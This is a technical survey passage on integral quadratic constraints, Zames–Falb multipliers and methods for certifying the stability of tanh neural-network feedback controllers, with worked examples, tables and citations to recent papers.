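For tanh and the signal v = (0.5, 1, 0), followed by zeros, the running sum is 0 after one step, −0.011 after two, and 0.170 after three. The total is nonnegative, as it is for every finite-energy signal, but the sum after two steps is negative.

The same total can also come from a hard constraint. Over all time, Σuₖ₋₁wₖ₋₁ equals Σuₖwₖ, so the expression

wₖ(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)

adds up to the same number. Its running sums on this signal are 0.018, 0.170 and 0.170, and they are never negative for any signal, by the telescoping argument with u and w exchanged. Both expressions have the same Π. *Robust Contraction Analysis of Nonlinear Systems via Differential IQC* (2019) accordingly attributes the distinction to the choice of Ψ and Q, which is not unique, and not to Π itself.

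Every frequency-domain IQC has a soft time-domain form, but some have no hard one. According to *Backward Reachability using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2020), the soft form is usually less restrictive when both exist. However, a proof that follows the system step by step cannot use the soft form directly.

### The stability theorem

Let G be the linear part of the loop, so that v = Gw plus any outside signals, and write G(ω) for its response at frequency ω. The theorem of Megretski and Rantzer has three conditions:

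1. G is stable on its own.
2. For every τ from 0 to 1, the loop with τφ in place of φ has a unique solution that depends only on past and present inputs, and τφ satisfies the IQC given by Π.
3. For some ε > 0, (G(ω), 1)\* Π(ω) (G(ω), 1) ≤ −ε at every frequency.

If they hold, outside signals with finite energy produce only signals with finite energy in the loop.

Suppose, for contradiction, that a nonzero finite-energy signal circulates in the loop without outside input. The IQC makes the integral nonnegative. But v = Gw, so condition 3 makes the integral at most −ε times the energy of w, up to a constant factor, and w must be zero. This does not rule out signals with infinite energy, which is why condition 2 involves τ. At τ = 0 there is no feedback, and the proof gradually raises τ to 1 while showing that stability cannot be lost in the process. Seiler, Packard and Balas note in *A Dissipation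 Inequality Formulation for Stability Analysis with Integral Quadratic Constraints* that this proof establishes a bound at every finite horizon, even though the constraints may hold only when integrated over all time.

The opening example passes the test with

Σₖ (vₖ − wₖ)(wₖ + 0.9wₖ₋₁) ≥ 0,

which is 0.9 times the odd one-step constraint plus 0.1 times the sector bound. In the loop, this sum equals minus the average over all frequencies of r(ω)|ŵ(ω)|², where, with z = e^{iω},

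r(ω) = Re [(1 + 0.9z)(z² + 1.5z + 0.92)/(z² − 0.5z)].

Since r never falls below 0.019, the sum is at most −0.019 times the energy of w, so the loop is stable by the theorem. The proof needs the activation to be odd as well as to have slopes between 0 and 1, because max(v, −1) also has slopes in that range, and with it the loop's signals never die out.

Condition 3 involves infinitely many frequencies, but the Kalman–Yakubovich–Popov lemma turns it into a single LMI that a computer can check, as *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018) describes. The LMI has an extra unknown, a symmetric matrix X.

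With a hard IQC, X also gives a more elementary proof. Let ξₖ contain everything stored in the linear system and the filter at step k, and let V(ξ) = ξᵀXξ. If there is no outside input, the LMI gives

V(ξₖ₊₁) − V(ξₖ) + zₖᵀQzₖ ≤ −ε(|ξₖ|² + wₖ²).

Summing this inequality up to step n makes the V terms telescope. If X has no negative eigenvalues and the sum of zₖᵀQzₖ is nonnegative, then the sum of |ξₖ|² + wₖ² is at most V(ξ₀)/ε for every n, so the state goes to zero. Both conditions are essential, and Seiler's *Stability Analysis with Dissipation Inequalities and Integral Quadratic Constraints* studies which choices of Ψ and Q guarantee them. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) relies on hard IQCs because this kind of proof still works when the linear part is replaced by a system that changes over time or is nonlinear, which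 has no frequency response G(ω) to test.

### Zames–Falb multipliers

The one-step constraint generalises to any time shift. For every integer j, positive or negative,

Σₖ (vₖ − wₖ)(wₖ − wₖ₋ⱼ) ≥ 0

over all time, since the sum of F(wₖ) − F(wₖ₋ⱼ) is zero. Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, derives the continuous-time version and calls it "remarkable, and perhaps unexpected". Now give the shift by j steps a weight hⱼ ≥ 0, with weights that add up to at most 1, and give the sector bound whatever is left. The result is

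Σₖ (vₖ − wₖ)(wₖ − Σⱼ hⱼwₖ₋ⱼ) ≥ 0.

The filter that subtracts this weighted sum from wₖ is a Zames–Falb multiplier. If φ is odd, the inequality for each shift also holds with a plus sign, so the hⱼ can have either sign and need only satisfy Σ|hⱼ| ≤ 1. The proof for the loop above used h₁ = −0.9, which is allowed only because tanh is odd.

(Turner credits R. O'Shea with the idea. Zames and Falb gave the rigorous treatment in 1968, and many authors now add O'Shea's name.)

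These are the only multipliers whose filters treat every time step alike. Van Scoy and Lessard state that the sum of products of output and filtered input is nonnegative for all increasing functions with φ(0) = 0 exactly when the filter satisfies these sign and sum conditions. They also show how to use negative j, which refers to future outputs, in a step-by-step proof by multiplying the current output by earlier inputs, as in the soft example. Every finite sum then corresponds to a doubly hyperdominant matrix, so it is nonnegative.

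When several neurons share an activation function, a multiplier can couple any neuron at one time with any neuron at another. As in the static doubly dominant matrices, the weights for each neuron, over all other neurons and all shifts, must sum to at most its own diagonal entry. The number of unknowns grows quickly, and fifty neurons with five steps in each direction give 2,500 × 11 = 27,500 weights.

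Carrasco and colleagues measured how much the filters help with a single neuron. The table shows the largest slope limit for which each test proves stability. The last column gives the limit for linear functions, which is an upper bound for any test whose function class includes them.

| Test case | Sector bound only | Multipliers, no oddness | Multipliers with oddness | Linear limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
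| 1 | 0.793 | 13.028 | 13.525 | 36.100 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.802 | 1.107 | 2.746 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.312 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 4 | 1.531 | 3.824 | 3.830 | 7.907 |
| 5 | 1.027 | 2.448 | 2.448 | 2.448 |
| 6 | 0.651 | 0.912 | 1.087 | 1.087 |

The last row is the opening example. Multipliers improve on the sector bound in every case, by a factor of 17 in case 1. Oddness raises the limit by 38% in case 2 and 19% in case 6, but hardly at all in cases 3 to 5. In cases 3, 5 and 6 the best result practically reaches the linear limit, leaving almost no room for improvement. In the others, the table does not show whether the gap to the linear limit comes from conservatism or from functions that destabilise the loop.

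Short filters often suffice. In case 1, one step in each direction gives a limit of 12.996, against 13.028 for the best length without oddness. In case 4, however, the limit without oddness rises from 2.590 with one step to 3.824 with 24. Longer filters should never do worse, since the extra weights can be zero, but rounding errors slightly lowered the results when Carrasco and colleagues used 100 steps.

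A good filter is hard to find in practice because, as Turner explains, the search must combine a condition at every frequency with a limit on the sum of |hⱼ| in time. With finitely many weights, this limit becomes a set of linear inequalities alongside the LMI. Carrasco and colleagues prove that if any Zames–Falb multiplier passes the test, so does one with finitely many weights.

### Why the value bound does not fit

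None of these constraints includes the fact that tanh stays between −1 and 1. That bound is 1 − w² ≥ 0, and the classical IQC cannot include the constant 1 because it is purely quadratic in v and w. Adding a constant signal does not help, because a signal that equals 1 forever has infinite energy. Summing the bound over time fails for the same reason, since Σ(1 − wₖ²) is infinite when w decays to zero and the inequality then gives no useful information.

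The Zames–Falb theorem is usually stated for bounded monotone functions. "Bounded" here means that |φ(x)| ≤ C|x| for some constant C, as Heath, Carrasco and Altshuller (2020) explain in a footnote in *Multipliers for nonlinearities with monotone bounds*. The identity function is bounded in this sense, although its values can be arbitrarily large.

Heath and colleagues bring in some information about the levels at which a function saturates by another route. Consider an increasing function that levels off at 2 for large inputs and at −1 for very negative ones. It is not odd, but it lies between two odd functions, one that saturates at ±1 and one that saturates at ±2, and their ratio never exceeds B = 2. The multiplier may then use weights of both signs, provided that

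(sum of the positive hⱼ) + B × (sum of the absolute values of the negative hⱼ) < 1.

With B = 1, this is nearly the same as the rule for odd functions, and as B grows it approaches the rule for functions without symmetry. A second constant, A, multiplies the positive weights and extends the rule to functions that are not quite increasing.

These rules concern products of v and w. When the constraint uses v − w instead, as it does for functions with slopes up to 1, the ratio must be recomputed. Heath and colleagues warn that the new constant can be arbitrarily large even if B is small.

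### A library for neural networks

*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks* (Grönqvist and Rantzer, 2022) collects the IQCs that hold for common activation functions. Most are for ReLU, and much of the list relies on y(y − x) = 0, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, none of which holds in general for tanh. Because y and y − x are nonnegative for ReLU, multiplying their values at different times also gives constraints that link those times.

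Tanh shares the constraints that depend only on slopes:

- the pairwise constraint between neurons that have the same function;
- Zames–Falb multipliers, within and between neurons;
- the incremental constraint on each neuron, Δw(Δv − Δw) ≥ 0.

Grönqvist and Rantzer list the multipliers for tanh in the form that ReLU satisfies. This form does not use the fact that tanh is odd, so a tanh network can use a larger set of multipliers than theirs. They also omit the Popov constraint from their list for tanh, although tanh satisfies it. In continuous time, the integral of tanh(v) times the rate of change of v equals the total change in ln cosh(v), which is zero for a signal that starts and ends at zero.

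Biases make this list shorter. A bias is a constant input that never dies out, so the signals in the loop do not have finite energy. The usual remedy is to choose a constant solution of the network as a reference and measure every signal from there. The biases cancel. But a neuron whose reference pre-activation is r now has the activation function

φᵣ(x) = tanh(x + r) − tanh(r),

and neurons with different r no longer have the same function.

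ReLU largely avoids this problem. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so dividing each neuron's signals by |r| leaves only three functions, for r = 1, 0 and −1. Constraints between neurons still hold within each group. Tanh does not scale this way, and Grönqvist and Rantzer conclude that only the incremental constraint remains for it.

That conclusion is stricter than necessary. Each φᵣ is increasing, has slopes between 0 and 1 and is zero at zero, and r does not change over time. Every neuron therefore still satisfies its own Zames–Falb constraints, and neurons with the same r can be coupled. However, φᵣ is not odd when r is nonzero. For r = 0.5 and the signal (−1, 1), the one-step sum is 0.832 with the minus sign but −0.198 with the plus sign.

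The rule of Heath and colleagues recovers part of the benefit of oddness. The ratio of −φᵣ(−x) to φᵣ(x) is cosh(x + r)/cosh(x − r), which for positive r rises from 1 towards e²ʳ, so B = 2.7 for r = 0.5. With v − w in place of v, the constant is about 6.2, so a negative weight uses six times as much of the allowance as a positive one. The rule gives hardly any benefit for neurons that rest far from zero.

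The shared time structure disappears when the reference is a second, time-varying run of the network, as in a sensitivity bound. The difference between the two outputs is then not a function of the difference between the inputs. An input difference of 1 can produce almost any output difference from 0 to 1 for ReLU, and from 0 to 0.924 for tanh.

Grönqvist and Rantzer use a small ReLU network to show how dropping constraints can loosen the bound. The network computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. With the full set of ReLU constraints, their program gives a bound of 1 on the gain, which is exact. With only the incremental constraint, it gives 2. Ten copies in a row still compute x, but multiplying their incremental bounds gives 1,024.

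### When the test fails

For about a decade, researchers suspected that the Zames–Falb test might be exact. Joaquin Carrasco conjectured that if no multiplier passes for a discrete-time linear system, the loop is not robustly stable over the class of increasing functions, meaning no single bound on the signals holds for the whole class.

Su, Seiler and colleagues (2021) proved parts of it in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers*. They showed that multipliers whose weights change from step to step describe the input-output signals of increasing functions exactly, apart from limiting cases. They also showed that if such a multiplier passes for a linear system that does not change over time, then one with fixed weights passes too. They could not prove the rest because the exact version of the S-procedure requires finitely many constraints, and an increasing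 function satisfies infinitely many over an unlimited time. With finitely many, they could prove necessity only for a larger class of nonlinearities.

In July 2026, Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of Stable Lur'e Systems for Which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb Stability Test Fails*, disproved the conjecture. The counterexample is the loop

vₖ₊₁ = −1.8vₖ − 0.9vₖ₋₁ + 1.1wₖ + 0.6wₖ₋₁,

where w = φ(v) has slopes between 0 and κ. Earlier work had shown that Zames–Falb multipliers prove stability only up to κ ≈ 1.841, and that some function destabilises the loop from κ ≈ 2.147 on. Nobody knew what happened in between.

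Zames–Falb multipliers use only products of an input with an output. Kharitenko also allowed products of two inputs and of two outputs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supplied a small example of what this adds. If an increasing function with φ(0) = 0 maps x₁ to y₁ and x₂ to y₂, then

x₁² + x₂² + y₁² + y₂² + 1.5x₁y₁ + 1.5x₂y₂ + 2x₂y₁ − 4x₁y₂ ≥ 0,

and this inequality is not a sum of squares plus a Zames–Falb inequality.

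Kharitenko finds all such inequalities over a window of N steps by going through the possible orderings of the N inputs and zero, as in the case-by-case description of slope-restricted functions. The table shows the largest κ that each set of constraints certifies.

| Steps in the window | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zames–Falb products only | 0.285 | 0.804 | 1.705 | 1.734 | 1.832 |
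| All products | 0.332 | 1.230 | 2.078 | 2.147 | 2.147 |

The larger set closes almost all of the gap. Kharitenko gives a certificate for κ = 2 in exact fractions to exclude rounding errors, and this value is already beyond what any Zames–Falb multiplier can prove. The larger set requires a separate matrix condition for each ordering, so a window of six steps needs 5,040 conditions.

The counterexample does not affect tanh, because it concerns functions without symmetry. For odd functions, the constraint

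Σₖ wₖ(uₖ + 0.9uₖ₋₁) ≥ 0, with uₖ = vₖ − wₖ/κ,

passes the frequency test in this very loop for κ = 2.17. It therefore covers φ(v) = 2.17 tanh(v), and it comes close to the linear limit of 2.176. Whether some other stable loop defeats the multipliers for odd functions is a question the counterexample leaves open.

When a test fails, the discrete-time method of Gyotoku and colleagues, like their continuous-time one, can sometimes show that no better test could succeed for the whole class of functions. A rank-one solution of the dual program gives a constant nonzero state and the inputs and outputs that the function must have there. Joining these points with straight lines completes the function.

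In the example for odd functions, the loop stays at the state (1.724, −0.169) if it starts there, although it returns to zero from (−0.5, −0.5). The function in this example gives 0.203 at input 1.196, where tanh gives 0.832. The example therefore rules out a stability proof for the whole class, but the loop could still be stable with tanh.

In discrete time, the dual solution guarantees only that the next state equals the current one or its negative, so Gyotoku and colleagues impose a sign condition to exclude the negative. This condition seems unnecessary for odd functions. If the state changes sign at one step, oddness makes it change back at the next, and the loop alternates between the two states forever.

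The method cannot find longer cycles. In the opening example, a constant nonzero state would require 0.5v = −2.92w, which is impossible when v and w have the same sign. The function max(v, −1) still destabilises that loop, with a three-step cycle.

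## How are they used to prove that a neural-network controller is stable?

A controller reads the state of a physical system and computes the next control input, which changes the state. To prove that a tanh network keeps the system stable, control engineers usually combine local quadratic constraints on its neurons with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the equilibrium that decreases at every step. This gives a set of starting states from which the system provably returns to its equilibrium. Yin and colleagues worked out the standard version in 2020. Later methods certify larger sets or handle harder systems, but usually need much more computation.

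### The loop and the region of attraction

Let x be the state of the system, for example the position and velocity of a machine, and let π be the network. In discrete time, with a linear model of the system, the loop is

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ,  uₖ = π(xₖ).

An equilibrium is a state x\* that the loop maps to itself. Its region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop returns to x\*. This set rarely has a formula, so the goal is to find a large set that provably lies inside it.

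The simplest Lyapunov function is V(x) = (x − x\*)ᵀP(x − x\*), where P is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The states with V(x) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid around x\*. If V decreases at every step that starts in the ellipsoid, the state never leaves it and approaches x\*, so the whole ellipsoid belongs to the region of attraction.

A loop with one state and one neuron shows how this works:

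xₖ₊₁ = 1.2xₖ − tanh(xₖ).

Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. Near zero, tanh(x) is almost x, so each step shrinks the state to about a fifth of its size. Far from zero, the control levels off at 1, which is too small to offset the growth. The state returns to zero from every starting point with |x| below about 4.9995 and diverges from those beyond it.

The global sector bound proves nothing here, because it allows tanh(x) to be 0, in which case the state grows. A local sector does better. For |x| ≤ 3.99, the ratio tanh(x)/x is at least ¼, so the slopes are ¼ and 1. With x for xₖ and w = tanh(x),

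x² − xₖ₊₁² = 1.92(w − x/4)(x − w) + 0.04x² + 0.92w².

The first term on the right is nonnegative by the local sector bound, and the others are squares. So x² decreases at every step, and every trajectory that starts with |x| ≤ 3.99 converges to zero. The same argument with other slopes works for any bound on |x| up to 4.99, which covers almost the whole region of attraction.

### The method of Yin, Seiler and Arcak

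When the network has many neurons and the system has several states, a semidefinite program has to find the certificate. Yin and colleagues first solve x\* = Ax\* + Bπ(x\*) for the equilibrium x\* and run the network on it to get the resting pre-activation and output of every neuron. They then measure every signal as a deviation from its resting value.

Next they assume that the pre-activation of each first-layer neuron i stays within dᵢ of its resting value. IBP turns these ranges into intervals for all the later layers, and each interval gives its neuron an offset local sector with slopes αᵢ and βᵢ. At this point the intervals still depend on the unproven first-layer assumption.

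The semidefinite program then looks for P and for one multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 per neuron. It has two kinds of conditions. The first is a matrix inequality which implies that

V(xₖ₊₁) − V(xₖ) + Σᵢ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αᵢΔvᵢ)(βᵢΔvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≤ −ε‖xₖ − x\*‖²

for some ε > 0, where Δvᵢ and Δwᵢ are the deviations of neuron i's input and output. As long as the sectors hold, the sum is nonnegative, so V decreases.

The other conditions justify the assumed range. If Wᵢ is the row of first-layer weights that feeds neuron i, the largest deviation of that neuron's pre-activation on the ellipsoid is √(WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢᵀ). The program requires this to be at most dᵢ for every neuron in the first layer. For any state in the ellipsoid, all the pre-activations therefore stay in their intervals, so the sectors are valid and V decreases. The next state is then also in the ellipsoid, so by induction the pre-activations stay in their intervals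 at every time step.

Many matrices P can satisfy these conditions. A small P gives a large ellipsoid, so the program minimises the trace of P (the sum of its diagonal entries).

Real systems are rarely linear and never known exactly, so Yin and colleagues split the system into a linear part and a "perturbation" containing everything else, such as a nonlinear force, a delay or a saturating motor. They describe the perturbation with hard IQCs, whose running sums are nonnegative at every time step, and add these to the same matrix inequality. This version of the theorem assumes that the equilibrium is at the origin.

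The IQC framework can also use the one-step constraint, which links each neuron's output to its previous one. This constraint requires a filter that stores one number per neuron. V must then depend on the stored numbers as well as the state of the system, so P gains one row and one column for every neuron. Because the filter starts from zero, the certified region is the slice of the larger ellipsoid where the stored numbers are zero.

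### The pendulum and the vehicle

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two controllers they had trained by reinforcement learning. Both networks have two hidden layers of 32 tanh neurons.

In the first example, a neural-network controller balances an inverted pendulum half a metre long, using a motor limited to 0.7 newton metres, slightly too weak to hold the pendulum horizontal. The equation of motion contains sin(θ), where θ is the angle from upright. The paper writes sin(θ) as θ minus a remainder, θ − sin(θ), and treats the remainder as the perturbation. For angles up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), the remainder's slope lies between 0 and 0.255, and its ratio to θ lies between 0 and 0.087. The neurons satisfy local sectors with a first-layer range of ±0.1. The program found an ellipse of safe starting states. The paper shows this ellipse only in a plot and does not report how much another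 set of constraints would have changed it.

The second network steers a car at 28 metres per second (about 100 km/h). The four states are the car's distance from the lane edge, its heading error, and the rates at which these two change. The analysis includes a steering limit of 30 degrees and an unknown dynamic error in the actuator of up to 10%. Here they ran the program with and without the one-step constraint, for a first-layer range of ±0.6:

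| Constraints on the neurons | Trace of P | det(P⁻¹) | Largest range with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| local sectors | 4.4 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | ±0.67 |
| local sectors and one-step constraint | 2.9 | 1.1 × 10⁶ | ±1.4 |

The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of det(P⁻¹), not to det(P⁻¹) itself as the paper states. The one-step constraint therefore makes the certified region about 1.9 times as large, not 3.4 times. In four dimensions, the axes are on average 17% longer.

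### Choosing the assumed range

A small range dᵢ keeps the sectors tight, but the ellipsoid has to fit inside the set of states for which the range holds. In the one-state example, a range of ±1 makes the proof easy, but the proof covers only starting states between −1 and 1. A larger range leaves more room for the ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, so fewer matrices P satisfy the decrease condition. The ellipsoid may then have to be narrow in some directions, and beyond some range no P satisfies the condition.

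The last column of the table shows this limit for the car. At ±0.67, the sectors in the first layer have slopes from 0.87 to 1. The proof fails with looser sectors unless it also uses the one-step constraint, which lets the lower slope fall to 0.63.

The slopes depend on the range in a complicated way, so the semidefinite program cannot optimise over both P and the range. Yin and colleagues suggest giving every first-layer neuron the same range, solving the program for each value in a grid, and keeping the largest ellipsoid.

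### Longer memory and coupled neurons

*Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities* (Pauli, Gramlich et al., 2021) extends the method to a much larger family of constraints, including more general sector constraints. Each neuron's output equals its input times a gain between αᵢ and βᵢ, and this gain may change at every step. The usual sector constraints give each neuron its own multiplier. The more general ones use a full-block multiplier, which can be any matrix whose quadratic inequality holds for every combination of gains in these intervals. Such a matrix can couple neurons even if they have different activation functions.

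For 64 neurons, a full-block multiplier has 8,256 entries to choose, compared with 64 for the usual diagonal one. Adding slope information about consecutive time steps raises this to 32,896. The multiplier must also pass the test for every combination of gains, and checking the extreme combinations directly takes 2⁶⁴ matrix conditions. Pauli and colleagues include full-block multipliers in their theorem but use only the diagonal version in their experiments, and they leave approximations that need less computation to future work.

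The other extension replaces the one-step constraint with acausal Zames-Falb multipliers, which relate a neuron's output to both earlier and later inputs. In the paper, they are written as hard constraints, so the step-by-step proof still works.

For the car, Pauli and colleagues reused the 2020 controller and searched for the best range in each case. The times are for solving one semidefinite program on a laptop:

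| Constraints on the neurons | Smallest trace | Largest range | Unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| local sectors | 3.842 | ±0.67 | 98 | 0.9 s |
| with one-step memory, past only | 2.726 | ±1.47 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| with one-step memory, past and future | 2.696 | ±1.51 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

If all the axes grew by the same factor, they would be 19% longer in the second row than in the first, and another 0.6% longer in the third. Going from the second row to the third multiplies the computing time by 17. Since the search for the best range solves the program many times, the acausal multipliers are hardly worth using on this network.

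They also tested a pendulum controller with two layers of five tanh neurons, trained to imitate model predictive control (MPC), which solves an optimisation problem at every step. The network has no biases, so the constraints can couple its neurons. Multipliers that treated each neuron separately gave almost no improvement over local sectors, while those that coupled neurons within a layer or across the whole network gave clearly larger regions. Coupling neurons mattered more than memory here. However, most trained networks have biases, which generally rule out such coupling.

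### Polynomial Lyapunov functions

An ellipsoid can be a poor fit for a region of attraction. Newton and Papachristodoulou allow V to be a polynomial of higher degree, whose level sets can have other shapes, and prove its decrease with a sum-of-squares certificate. They also work in continuous time, so their proof covers the differential equation itself, whereas the proofs for the pendulum and the car above cover a model that advances in 0.02-second steps.

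In continuous time, the state changes at rate f, and V decreases along the motion if its derivative, ∇V·f, is negative. The program proves this from the neurons' sector and slope restrictions and the limits on the states, using multipliers that can be polynomials. A second program then searches for the largest level set of V within the state limits.

The polynomials also have lower degree in continuous time. If V has degree four and f has degree three, ∇V·f has degree six. The discrete-time condition instead includes V evaluated at the next state, and this polynomial has degree twelve. For one small example, the discrete version was too large to solve.

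The main comparison uses the pendulum. The program assumes angles within ±0.3 radians and angular velocities within ±1.4 radians per second, and it bounds θ − sin(θ) with a sector. A V of degree four gave a noticeably larger region than the quadratic functions of Pauli and colleagues, even those with coupled neurons. However, the earlier regions are for a linearised pendulum, and both results appear only in a plot. Newton and Papachristodoulou say they use the earlier controller, but they describe it as having five layers of five neurons, not two. They also tried the method of Yin and colleagues on this problem, but its program had no solution.

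In another test, a tanh network with five layers of five neurons stabilised a three-state system with a product of two states in one of its equations. A quadratic V was enough, and the certified region was close to the true one found by exhaustive search. A third test showed that the pendulum controller still works for any pendulum length between 0.2 and 0.8 metres, but only when the pendulum starts very close to upright.

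These networks are all small because the program grows quickly with the number of neurons. With 25 neurons and three variables for the pendulum, a polynomial of degree four already needs a basis of 435 monomials. To handle larger systems, the authors suggest splitting the program into blocks, as they did for networks without feedback.

### One sector for the whole network

Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues avoid the semidefinite program for a special class of systems. In a positive system, quantities such as concentrations or populations start nonnegative and stay nonnegative. The method propagates local sectors through a network without biases and ends with a single pair of slopes for the whole network:

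γ₁y ≤ π(y) ≤ γ₂y for all y in the assumed range,

where y = Cx is the measured output. Two checks then suffice. The matrix A + Bγ₁C must have no negative off-diagonal entries, which keeps the states nonnegative, and A + Bγ₂C must describe a stable linear system. Every trajectory that stays in the range then converges exponentially.

This test is a version of Aizerman's conjecture, which says that a loop is stable with every function in a sector if it is stable with every straight line in that sector. The conjecture holds for positive systems, so the test is valid for them. It fails in general, and the earlier three-step cycle with max(v, −1) is a counterexample.

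Their example has two states, and the network imitates a standard industrial controller. The sector is valid for y up to 12.2, and a simple bound on how far y can rise along a trajectory shows that all nonnegative starting states with y ≤ 5.12 are safe. (Without an intermediate rounding, the limit is 5.08.) The calculation took half a millisecond. The method of Yin and colleagues took about one second and gave a smaller region.

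A second variant of the method gave the largest region of all, an ellipse. It tests the decrease of V only at sampled points on the boundaries of growing ellipses, so it could miss a violation between samples, and the result is good evidence but not a proof.

### Training the controller and its certificate together

If a trained network fails the test, the designer can change it. Training a network to satisfy a stability condition is difficult because the matrix inequality contains products of the weights with P and the multipliers, and because the local sectors change with the weights.

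*Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (November 2026) proves stability for a system with infinitely many states. The system is a quantity that diffuses along a line and also grows through a reaction. A tanh network can act on it only by setting its value at one end. The quantity is a sum of infinitely many wave-like modes. Without control, the first two modes in the paper's example grow and the rest decay.

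The network reads only the first few modes, but its control signal disturbs all of them. A proof for the first few modes would therefore not cover the real system. The paper adds the neglected modes to the Lyapunov function:

V = ZᵀPZ + γ Σₙ zₙ²/λₙ,

where Z contains the modes that the network reads, zₙ is the size of a neglected mode, and λₙ grows with its frequency. Dividing by λₙ keeps the total effect of the control finite. The constraints on the neurons are ordinary local sectors from IBP. Together with this V, they prove that the complete system returns to zero exponentially from every start in the certified region. Because of the division by λₙ, the proof measures distance in a way that gives little weight to rapid spatial variations.

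Reading a third mode makes the proof easier. It reduces the coefficient that measures the control's effect on the neglected modes from 0.099 to 0.067, and the certified region in the plane of the first two modes grows.

Training alternates between gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to imitate an MPC controller while staying close to the current certificate, and a semidefinite program, which improves the certificate for those weights. This procedure may not converge, so the method ends by freezing the network, recomputing its sectors, and accepting it only if all the inequalities hold. Raising the objective's emphasis on region size from 1 to 50 enlarged the certified region but made the controller react more slowly. The certified network computes a control signal in about 8 microseconds, and MPC takes roughly 2,000 times as long.

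Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use quadratic constraints only for the unknown parts of the system. For the known parts, including the network and the sine in the pendulum equation, they use the branch-and-bound verifier α,β-CROWN. Training searches for states that violate the stability condition and adjusts the controller and the Lyapunov function to remove the violations. The Lyapunov function is a quadratic multiplied by 1 + a·tanh(ψ(x) − ψ(0)), where ψ is a neural network and a is less than 1. This factor is always positive because tanh stays between −1 and 1.

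The method was tested in two experiments on a pendulum with an eight-neuron ReLU controller. In one, the proof had to bound the effect of a disturbance in the motor. In the other, the actual torque could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%, and only this unknown error was described by a quadratic constraint. Areas are given in radians times radians per second.

| Method | Disturbance: area | Time | Unknown torque error: area | Time |
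|---|---|---|---|---|
| quadratic constraints for everything | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| α,β-CROWN, V trained | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| α,β-CROWN, V and controller trained | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

Most of the improvement comes from changing the verifier, before any training. The first two rows of the disturbance experiment differ by a factor of 51, but probably not all of that is due to quadratic constraints. The baseline keeps P fixed and searches only for the largest level set, while Yin and colleagues optimise P for the problem. The baseline also has no constraints with memory.

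The α,β-CROWN results also have small gaps. The verifier skips a small ball around the equilibrium because it can only prove strict inequalities. It also checks a box that should contain the whole region, but Junnarkar and colleagues find this box by sampling and adding a margin. The controller here has two internal states, so the verifier only has to split boxes in four dimensions, plus one for the disturbance or the unknown error. A system with many states would be much harder to verify.

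### Large networks in feedback

The matrix inequality of Yin and colleagues has a row for every neuron, so it becomes impractical for large networks. The alternative that requires the least computation is the small-gain test. It replaces the network with a bound on its Lipschitz constant, and proves stability if this bound times the gain of the rest of the loop is less than 1. The test uses no other information about how the network and the system interact, and can fail to prove stability even for loops that are very stable.

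*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (September 2026) falls between these two approaches. It starts from the full inequality, with an incremental slope constraint on every neuron, and uses fast layer-by-layer Lipschitz methods to eliminate most of the layers. The remaining inequality depends on the widths of the last two layers but not on the depth, and it includes the small-gain test as a special case. An alternating procedure then updates the variables that link the network to the rest of the loop, which tightens the bound.

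The result compares two runs of the loop and does not require a known equilibrium. It proves that the two runs approach each other if they receive the same outside input. If the inputs differ, it bounds the total difference between their outputs over time. Two runs can approach each other without either settling down, so proving that all runs converge to the same point also requires one run that converges.

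The constraints assume slopes from 0 to 1 everywhere, so the proof holds for all starting states. Because a slope of 0 is allowed, the proof also has to cover a network whose output never changes, so the physical system must be stable without any control. A global proof is impossible for tanh controllers of unstable systems because those systems are not stable from every starting state. In the one-state example, a run from 4 returns to zero but a run from 6 diverges. These controllers need a local proof, which assumes a limited range and covers only a region inside it.

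## Where are these constraints used when nothing is learned?

A proof with quadratic constraints uses only the shape of tanh, so it also covers other components with the same shape. Control engineers use the constraints for actuators that hit their limits and for friction, and optimisation researchers use them to prove how fast algorithms converge. These components share some properties of tanh but not all:

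| Component | Never decreases | Largest slope | Odd | Bounded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | yes | 1 | yes | yes |
| saturation | yes | 1 | yes | yes |
| dead zone | yes | 1 | yes | no |
| friction with sticking | nearly | jumps at zero | yes | yes |
| gradient of a smooth convex function | yes | L | not in general | not in general |

### Saturation and the dead zone

An actuator that can push with at most 100 newtons delivers the commanded force up to that limit, and 100 newtons for any larger command. With the limit scaled to 1, this is the saturation function sat(x), which equals x between −1 and 1, −1 below that range and 1 above it. It differs from tanh most at x = ±1, by 0.238. The sector, slope and value bounds for tanh all apply to sat, as do the pairwise constraints and the Zames–Falb multipliers for odd functions.

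Unlike tanh, saturation also has an exact quadratic description. The equation y = sat(x) holds exactly when

(1 − y)(y − x) ≥ 0,  (1 + y)(x − y) ≥ 0  and  1 − y² ≥ 0.

The first two constraints are offset sectors with their tips at the corners of the graph. If y is strictly between −1 and 1, they give y ≥ x and y ≤ x, so y = x. If y = 1, the second gives x ≥ 1, and if y = −1, the first gives x ≤ −1.

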